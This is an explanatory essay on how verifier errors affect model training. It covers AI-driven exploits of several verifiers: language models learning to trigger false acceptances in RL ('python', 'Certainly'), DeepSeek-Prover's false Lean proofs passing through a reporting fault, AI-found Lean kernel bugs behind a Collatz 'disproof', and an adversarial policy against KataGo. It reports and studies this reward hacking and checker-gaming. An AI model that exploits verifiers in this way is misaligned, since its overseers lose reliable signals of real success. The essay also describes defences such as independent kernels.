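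J also does not determine how good a verifier is for resampling. A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 and one with τ = 0.85 and f = 0 both have J = 0.85, but at p = 0.02 the precision ceiling is 27% for the first and 100% for the second. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between perfect accuracy and the ceiling is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), so it depends on J together with the overall acceptance rate s. This may explain the conflicting advice that Gupta and Joshi note, with some researchers telling practitioners to maximize a verifier's precision and others telling them to maximize J. Precision matters for picking one answer out of many, while J matters for learning, provided that the errors are random.

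### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Most verifiers err systematically. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such errors by training language models on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added one deliberate error at a time to this verifier and kept the exact version so they could track both the reward the model received and the share of its answers that were right. Each run had up to 500 updates with 256 answers each.

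The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training. Before training, the share was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
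| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors lowered the score by only a few points even though f was 0.5. The false rejections had almost no effect because the model stopped using the marker and then learned normally. Models can work around even extreme false rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

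The false acceptances that a model could trigger did far more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting almost every answer by about the fiftieth update. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy also plateaued with "Certainly", which the model put in front of its usual, mostly correct working.

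With "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. The reward now favoured this way of answering, which was nearly always wrong, and the model lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

To predict which outcome would follow, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse the answers containing it do, by the exact verifier, than the average answer to the same question. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be right more often than others. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-token phrases, including those below. A model trained with the exact verifier scores about 0.9.

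| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A trigger that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse if it is frequent. In the first row, the model ended up repeating the question's instructions over and over. If the trigger is rare, it fades and does no harm. A trigger that goes with right answers leads to a plateau whether it is frequent or rare, because training on right answers makes it more common anyway.

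The exponential-weights model explains part of this. A reachable exploit becomes more common only while the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts honest answers, and honest answers improve during training. Egashira and colleagues tested a "python" rule that applied only half of the time. An exploit with a 50% acceptance rate is accepted more often than honest answers when the model gets a fifth of its sums right, but less often once the model gets most of them right. The training curve was close to that of the exact verifier. With a rule that applied 80% of the time, learning was slow but did not fully collapse.

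Whether optimization reaches a false acceptance also depends on the model. One model had already been trained to follow instructions and never wrote "python" in its answers, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

The initial value of f is a poor guide to the outcome. When the researchers narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, f started lower but the outcome was worse. They suggest that the one-sided rule led the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

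When an exact verifier was used for one update in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took an exact check on every second update. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments used one arithmetic task, and the researchers chose the errors by hand. The phrases they called rare appeared in about one in twenty answers, far more often than a subtle exploit would.

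### False acceptances that training did not exploit

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that training does not exploit every systematic false acceptance. The experiment used the errors of a real test suite, and Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the margin for judging them before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP exercises. In one group of runs, the reward was based on the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it was based on the added tests of MBPP+, about a hundred per exercise. Each group had five runs of 400 updates, and all other settings were the same. Zhang then scored both groups with the larger test suites on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

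The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but were only 0.20 points worse on the new exercises. The upper confidence bound on that second difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests, 14.5% failed the added tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share did not grow when Zhang extended the runs to 800 updates either.

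The model was collecting reward for wrong programs but not learning to write more of them. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the exercise where confirmed wrong programs appeared most persistently, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on a trick. This is what the exponential-weights model predicts for accidental false acceptances. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass the three tests of one exercise, but writing such programs earns no reward on the next. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they get the same reward, so the update does not favour either.

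Some of the apparent false acceptances were not errors. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the added tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty added tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Stroebl and colleagues treated the added tests as the truth in their earlier experiment, so they may have overstated the share of accepted programs that were wrong on MBPP.

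Two other model families gave similar results for where the false acceptances occurred. But all three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the runs were short. A larger model might find an exploit that these could not. Zhang also reports a hint of harm on the 47 new exercises with the weakest original tests, where models trained on the added tests scored 1.6 points higher. Five exercises account for 60% of that gap, which did not replicate cleanly in the other families. The study shows that training can leave systematic false acceptances unexploited, but not that it usually does.

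### How far the finding generalizes

Gupta and Joshi also conclude, from a survey of 58 studies, that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model in training can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the model can find and reproduce lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger fall in between. Zhang's weak tests did almost no damage, but wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they affected 10% of the questions and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them.

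According to the survey, a model's starting habits also matter. In one study it covers, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and both lost nearly all their real ability to solve the tasks. Two of eight models without this preparation also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stopped improving. Another study found that models return to a failed exploit most readily when honest reward is scarce, which agrees with the effect of the honest success rate in the exponential-weights model.

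The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained models on long, many-step agent tasks, although audits have found exploitable verifiers for such tasks. Because the studies differ so much, the survey compares the direction of effects but not their size.

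The conclusion that training reinforces exploitable errors is also partly true by definition, because Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. The finding is useful only if someone can tell beforehand which errors the model can trigger, and measuring f once is not enough for that. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language-model verifier without access to the right answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one.

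Better predictions are possible, but they require a check more accurate than the verifier being assessed. Egashira and colleagues needed an exact verifier to compute the conditional advantage. Zhang's method takes less work. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. The exercises with the most such programs were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80). For 250 exercises, this takes 4,000 programs, and an exploit that appears once in a million attempts has a 99.6% chance of appearing in none of them.

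## Proof checkers

A proof checker accepts a statement only with a complete formal proof, so it rejects an answer that merely looks right. An optimizer can still find a bug in the checker, a fault in the software that reports the checker's result, or a statement that is easier to prove than the designers intended. Since 2025, people and AI systems have found examples of each in Lean.

### From a proof script to a checked term

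Lean is one of several proof assistants. Every statement in Lean is a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof that something holds for every n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. To check a proof, Lean computes its type and compares that type with the statement.

In Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, James Hanson gives an example from the library, the theorem that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers n and m from 0 up. Its proof is `fun n m => rfl`, a function that takes n and m and returns `rfl`, the proof that a thing equals itself. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The checker rewrites the left side with the second rule, finds the same expression on both sides, and accepts the proof. If the statement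 were n + (m + 1) = n + m, the two sides would become (n + m) + 1 and n + m, and the checker would reject the proof.

Most proofs are too long to write this way, so the work happens in stages.

1. The author, a person or a language model, writes the statement and a script. The script consists mostly of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "find a theorem in the library that fits here".
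2. Lean's front end runs the tactics and assembles a proof term, one long expression with every detail filled in.
3. The front end sends the statement and the term to the kernel, a much smaller program that contains no tactics. The kernel computes the term's type, compares it with the statement, and stores the theorem if the two match.
4. Lean displays errors and warnings. One warning appears when a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step. The command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions on which a stored theorem rests.

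The script and the tactics do not have to be correct. A tactic could call a language model or guess at random, and a bad guess would only produce a term that the kernel rejects. The method therefore suits machine-written proofs, since the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the script. But false rejections are common, because a correct idea never becomes a theorem if the front end cannot turn it into a term.

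Anyone who does not want to rely on Lean's own kernel can also check a proof with an independent kernel, which is a separate program. An exporter writes the theorem and everything it depends on to a file, and the independent kernel checks that file. Even Hanson's one-line theorem takes 572 lines in this format, because the file also has to define numbers, equality and addition.

### What the trusted base contains

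The trusted base of a Lean theorem includes the kernel's code, the compiler that builds it, the hardware that runs it, Lean's logic, and three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom makes equivalent objects equal in the quotient type that groups them, and the axiom of choice picks an element from any type that has one.

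Some Lean tactics increase the amount of code that must be trusted. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the tactic `native_decide` compiles a program, runs it, and adds an axiom that lets the proof rely on the result. Trusting the proof then requires trusting the whole compiler, and known bugs in that part of Lean have led to proofs of `False`.

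In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof, and a proof of it could be used to prove any other statement. A kernel bug that allows a proof of False is therefore a reachable false acceptance that works on every problem, unlike the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, each of which happened to pass the tests of one exercise.

Lean files may also contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. A malicious one can make Lean accept a bad proof without any bug in the kernel's logic, because it runs in the same process. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which compares a submission with a trusted file that holds the statement and allows only a conservative set of axioms. When an independent kernel reads an exported proof, the trusted base also includes the exporter and the parser, since a parser that misreads a file can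 change what a theorem means.

### Independent kernels and the Lean Kernel Arena

A second kernel helps because a different programmer, working in a different language, will probably make different mistakes. Suppose Lean's kernel and an independent one each accept one in 10,000 wrong proofs. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one wrong proof in 100 million. The most widely used independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

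The Lean Kernel Arena measures soundness and completeness directly by running each checker on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, of which 27 accepted no invalid proofs. The table shows six of the 36. The times are for checking mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the Arena calculates them from the number of instructions each checker runs.

| Checker | Written in | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Declined, crashed or out of time | Time for mathlib |
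|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| lean4cobol | COBOL | 0 | 21 | 10 | none |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 | 2 | none |

Checking with several kernels takes little time, since the fastest checks all of mathlib in about a minute. The scores are harder to convert into a false acceptance rate f, because the 97 invalid proofs were chosen to expose kernel bugs, and many were written down after a real kernel had accepted them. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect score would still be compatible with an f of up to about 3%.

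It is also not always clear what a checker should do. Breitner, who runs the Arena, says there is little to go by except the behaviour of the official kernel. In January 2026 the Arena counted an error against nanoda because it accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody can prove False that way, but the official kernel rejects them, so Bailey added the check to match it. The Arena now leaves 30 unsettled cases out of the scoring. One is the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, a definition that some kernels accept and others reject, though it is not known to lead to False.

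### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI's help. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

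The developers' account, which Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length, traces the acceptance to two unrelated bugs. The kernel's bug concerned types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a tree may consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and checks that type instead. Some containers take an extra argument that their contents don't use. The auxiliary type omitted this argument, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and build a proof of False from the result.

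nanoda did check that argument. Its bug was in its treatment of projections, expressions that extract one field from a structured object, because it did not verify which type of object the projection named. The meaningless argument in Kumar's proof was a projection of this kind, so Lean's kernel skipped it and nanoda accepted it.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the report on Lean. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

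Normal use of Lean would not have triggered the kernel bug, because the front end checks the argument, but the proof used a metaprogram to send its definition directly to the kernel. The release note from Lean (2026) confirms that the bug worked even against comparator, the recommended defence against malicious proofs. Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That bug required a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process, and Lean (2026) notes that comparator users were safe from it.

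The developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works if people keep both kernels up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. But the figure of one in 100 million assumes that wrong proofs arise by accident. This proof combined two unrelated bugs on purpose, so the two kernels' acceptances were not independent. An optimizer can look for a weakness in each kernel separately and then combine them. Kernels can also be less independent than they seem. lean4lean shared the bug in Lean's kernel because its author had carried over the official handling of these definitions.

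A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a Collatz disproof deserved suspicion even after two kernels had accepted it. Suppose that one in a million such announcements is right, and that one in 10,000 wrong ones passes both kernels. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the disproof is right by 10,000, but the chance is still only about 1%.

### Searches for other bugs

The Lean Kernel Arena now tests for the Collatz bug. Its *Test "nested-unused-param"* presents the same kind of definition and requires the checker to reject it. Lean's kernel passes because its developers fixed the bug, so rejecting every invalid proof in the Arena mainly shows that a kernel resists known attacks.

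Another test comes from a bug involving hashes, short numbers that a program computes from longer expressions to compare them quickly. Different expressions occasionally share a hash. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that such a collision could make a comparison succeed that would otherwise have failed, until the developers changed how the kernel stores its earlier comparisons.

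Other proof assistants have the same problem. In March 2026, experts guided Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in a search that found seven proofs of False in the proof assistant Rocq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel, but the kernel may still have had such bugs, since the search missed both July bugs unless the developers introduced them after March. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case.

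Some false proofs pass because they bypass the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

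The developers could repair all of these bugs because someone published them. An optimizer that only receives a reward does not report the bugs it finds. If a model in training found the Collatz bug, its reward would rise on every problem at once, and people would have to notice the bug by inspecting the proofs.

### A reporting fault that looked like a skill

This happened on a smaller scale in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained language models to write Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (*DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025) tested them on PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems. The large model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49. A small model, with 7 billion, solved 13 others, for a total of 62.

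The paper's first version calls this "an unexpected finding" under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". It reports that the small model often used two library items about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the large model did not. It presumes that this was a discovery, and suggests that the technique let the small model solve problems that require careful handling of such numbers.

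The paper's results contained a hint that something was wrong. The 13 problems came from the small model's quick mode, which writes a proof without reasoning first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this mode solved 23 PutnamBench problems, while the same model solved 11 when it reasoned first and the large model solved 16 in its quick mode. But on ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, the small model's quick mode was the weakest of the four combinations of model and mode.

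Within a day of the announcement, participants in Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), another discussion on the Lean forum, noticed that the paper's two example proofs of the technique hardly proved anything. One of the problems is to prove that if an n × n table of 1s and −1s has mutually orthogonal rows and contains an a × b block of ones, then a × b is at most n. The model rewrote this inequality in terms of cardinal numbers, then used the tactic `apply?` for the remaining step, which was still the entire problem.

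`apply?` searches the library for a theorem that finishes the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with a `sorry`, which should trigger a warning. But cardinal numbers involve universe levels, Lean's ranking of types that prevents paradoxes. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a mismatch of levels made the front end stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Because Lean reported no problem, DeepSeek's software recorded a success.

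Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs of this kind, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. He worked out that `#print axioms` would have exposed them by reporting that the theorem did not exist. An independent check of the exported proofs, which he otherwise considers the gold standard, would have missed them, because the false theorem never reached the first kernel and so was never in the export.

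Forum members also argued about what to call the fault. Rute first described it as a soundness bug, and Patrick Massot objected that the term refers only to the kernel. Rute gave up the term but pointed out that a student could use the same trick to cheat on an assignment. Both points hold because they concern different verifiers. The kernel accepted no invalid proofs, but the combination of Lean 4.9.0 and DeepSeek's software, which determined the model's reward, accepted the trick whenever the conditions for it were present.

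Reinforcement learning made the trick easy to find. Each training update used 8,192 proofs, 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and gave every accepted proof a reward of 1. A trick that occurs in one proof out of 10,000 would turn up in more than half of such updates. Rute was surprised that the model did not use it everywhere, and another participant suspected that training had not gone on long enough. The choice of training problems may also have limited the trick's spread. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that the model could already solve at least sometimes, and under the exponential-weights model, frequent success with valid proofs slows the spread of an exploit. On miniF2F, where the models solve most problems, the trick appears in a single published proof. No experiment has tested these explanations, and nobody has reported how many of the other 11 PutnamBench successes were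 real.

### Statements that do not say what people meant

A proof can pass every kernel without exploiting a bug and still be worthless if the formal statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers, including miniF2F, ProofNet and DeepSeek's ProverBench. They ran automatic checks on 13 variants of these collections, with 10,318 statements in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about risky constructions. For 398 findings, the software could certify a defect, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction among its assumptions.

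These totals do not give an error rate. Of the 398 certified defects, 199 are statements that ProverBench declares as axioms, which a prover can "prove" by citing them. The other 12 variants have 190 certified defects among 9,993 statements, or about 2%, with problems shared between variants counted more than once. But the checks cannot detect a statement that is sensible but different from the original problem.

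One vacuous statement came from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The original problem is to prove that if an infinite word made of the letters a and b has minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ, then it contains at least n short words of a particular kind. The formal version expressed "minimal period" by assuming that the word does not repeat with any period smaller than N, including 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean every word has period 0, and the assumptions contradict each other. A few lines derive False from them, and any conclusion then follows. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the implication is true. Requiring the smaller period to be greater than 0 repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

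A weakened statement is harder to spot because it is true and looks reasonable. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

whenever a, b and c are the side lengths of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. A prover can earn full credit without discovering that equality requires a = b = c. The version by the company Harmonic includes this condition. Rute calls that version the most cleaned up, yet it weakens a different problem. Where the original defines an operation a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 * 6, Harmonic's statement is just the sum 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

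Defects can also make a problem impossible. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A problem in the FormalMath collection compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of M. In the Lean version, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the smallest number in N is 5, while M contains 2. The statement that N contains M is therefore false, and no prover can prove it unless the kernel has a bug.

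To see how such errors affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 certifiably defective statements. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, however, lowered the provers' scores. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, a benchmark's overall score gives little information about either.

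Among accepted proofs, however, they do not cancel. Suppose, in an invented example, that a collection has 100 statements, of which 90 are faithful, 7 are false and 3 are so weak that any prover can prove them. A prover that solves a tenth of the faithful statements gets 9 of them and all 3 weak ones, so a quarter of its accepted proofs are exploits, although only 3% of the statements are too weak. A prover that solves 90% of the faithful statements gets 81, and the share of exploits falls to 3.6%. The share of exploits therefore rises as the faithful statements get harder to prove. This is a particular danger with open problems, where provers have the lowest success rate on faithful statements.

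Aristotle, a proving system made by Harmonic, resolved Erdős problem 124 by finding a trivial proof of a formulation weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formulation before. A strong prover can therefore be useful for testing statements, provided that people reread the statement when a proof is unexpectedly easy.

Reading all the statements takes expert time, and automation is not yet a substitute. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known errors. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. It was weakest on translations that misrepresent the problem rather than omit part of it. With a formal proof, no judge needs to read the proof, but a human or a language model must still compare the statement with the intended problem, and these kinds of verifier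 have the highest error rates.

### What a kernel acceptance licenses

If an up-to-date kernel has accepted a theorem, and `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms, a reader can conclude that the formal statement follows from those axioms. The remaining doubt is negligible if the proof's author was not looking for kernel bugs, because the kernel bugs of 2026 were hard to trigger by accident, and the Collatz bug required a metaprogram. If the proof comes from an optimizer that gains whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the exported proof should also be checked with comparator and at least one independent kernel, because, according to a later Lean release note, some soundness bugs survive the export and affect comparator when it works alone.

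Even after a checker accepts a proof, someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses to confirm that the original problem is solved. They don't have to read the proof, which can save a lot of reading. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while the formal proof that Claude completed in 2026 is of "vast size", according to Trail of Bits. This saves less when the statement depends on many new definitions, because an error in any of them can change what the statement means.

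Another quick way to detect some exploits is to try to prove the opposite conclusion by the same method. This works when a trick proves False or uses contradictory assumptions, because the trick then proves the negation equally well. Gopinathan exposed the Collatz disproof in essentially this way. The test does not detect a weakened statement, because that statement is true and its negation has no proof. Only a comparison with the original problem would have revealed that half of the 1983 Olympiad question was missing.

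## Game rules and learned evaluations in Go programs

A program that plays the board game Go relies on two verifiers. The rules determine exactly who won a finished game. During a game, a neural network estimates who will win, and its estimate can be badly wrong.

### How the rules score a finished game

Two players, Black and White, take turns either placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes the group from the board. Two passes in a row end the game.

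Go programs commonly score games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judgment. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. White also gets a bonus, often 6.5 points, for moving second. If Black has 185 points and White has 176 before the bonus, White's total is 182.5 and Black wins by 2.5. As a verifier of who won a game, this scoring procedure has f = 0 and τ = 1, and its trusted base is a short program that plays out the moves and counts the points.

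In principle the rules also settle every unfinished position. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is a loss for the opponent, and repeating this reasoning to the end of every possible game gives the exact answer. But *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts the size of Go at about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves. No computer can go through them all, so a program has to estimate.

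### How AlphaGo estimated the winner

To build AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online server to estimate how likely a strong human is to play each possible move. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which a program plays against itself or its earlier versions. The copy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and ended up winning more than 80% of its games against the original.

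Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a single position. They first used complete human games, but the network largely memorized the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. Its error was 0.37 on new positions and 0.19 on training positions. They therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself and took only one position from each. The error was then 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions.

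The rules determined the correct winner of each of these games. But the value network learned who wins when this policy plays both sides, which can differ from who would win with best play. If neither side ever attacks a certain kind of weak group, such groups survive in every game, and the network learns that they are safe.

### How search combines the two

AlphaGo did not simply play the move that its networks preferred. It looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position:

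1. The simulation follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet explored. A move is promising if its average result so far is good, or if the policy network considers it likely and the search has seldom tried it.
2. The program evaluates the new position twice. The value network estimates the winner, and a fast, weak policy plays the game out to the end, where the rules score it.
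3. The program averages the two results and uses them to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often. Suppose the value network gives a position 0.4 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the quick playout ends in a loss. The program averages the two and scores the position (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. The network estimates the result of a game between strong players, while the playout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the network or only playouts.

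In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

A year later DeepMind removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random play and uses a single network for both jobs. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. The program plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, and the search produces better move probabilities, π, than the network alone. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Training then reduces the loss

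(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the estimate towards the true result, and the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search preferred. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil.

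AlphaGo Zero also dropped the quick playouts. Its search still uses the rules to find legal moves, but it gets an exact result only when a simulation reaches the end of the game. In the middle of a game, its estimate of who is winning comes almost entirely from the network.

To save computing time, the program resigned a training game when the network's estimate of its chance of winning fell below a threshold. The researchers played 10% of the games to the end anyway to check the resignations, and they set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were ones the program could have won. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* applied the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

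### Move 37

The best-known surprise in computer Go came at move 37 of the second game against Lee, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where humans hardly ever play at that stage. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, an online reference entry, the policy network estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move. That is an estimate of how humans play, not of AlphaGo's chance of winning.

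The search formula shows how such an unlikely move can still win out. AlphaGo ranked moves by their average result plus a bonus of

c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + simulations of this move),

where P is the policy network's probability and c is a constant. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million simulations have run and none has tried a move with P = 0.0001. Its bonus is 0.1c. A popular move with P = 0.3 and 300,000 simulations has a bonus of only about 0.001c. The search therefore tries the unlikely move at some point, and if the results are good it goes on trying it.

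According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake, but it later proved decisive. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, describes how the commentators' shock gave way to words like "beautiful" and "creative", and notes that Lee took 15 minutes to answer the move. AlphaGo won the game.

A search for high estimates can also find positions that the network overrates, so move 37 could have been an error of the value network. The win is good evidence that it was not a blunder, because one of the world's best players had more than a hundred moves in which to punish it. If AlphaGo would have won 80% of the time after a good move and 10% of the time after a blunder, the win multiplies the odds that the move was good rather than a blunder by 8. But if the alternative is a slight mistake that would have lowered the chance of winning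 to 70%, the win multiplies the odds by only 1.14. The rules determine who won the game, but not which moves were good.

The same difficulty arose in the fifth game, where AlphaGo made an early move that, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win did not settle which it was.

All five games in this match ended by resignation, so none was scored under the rules, and each result depended on one side's judgment of an unfinished position. In the second game the judgment was Lee's, and a top professional is unlikely to resign a game he could win. In the fourth, which Lee won, AlphaGo resigned after its value network's estimates had been badly wrong. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,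 as reporting that the network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, just after an unexpected move by Lee, and that the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87.

### An attack through passing

Lee had to find the weakness during a game, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for one in KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo, which David Wu built along the lines of AlphaZero, was the strongest Go program available to the public.

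Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only on its own moves in games against KataGo, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides learn. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary started from random play, so it would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength KataGo and learned little. They first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough.

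The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo network playing without search, which is roughly as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

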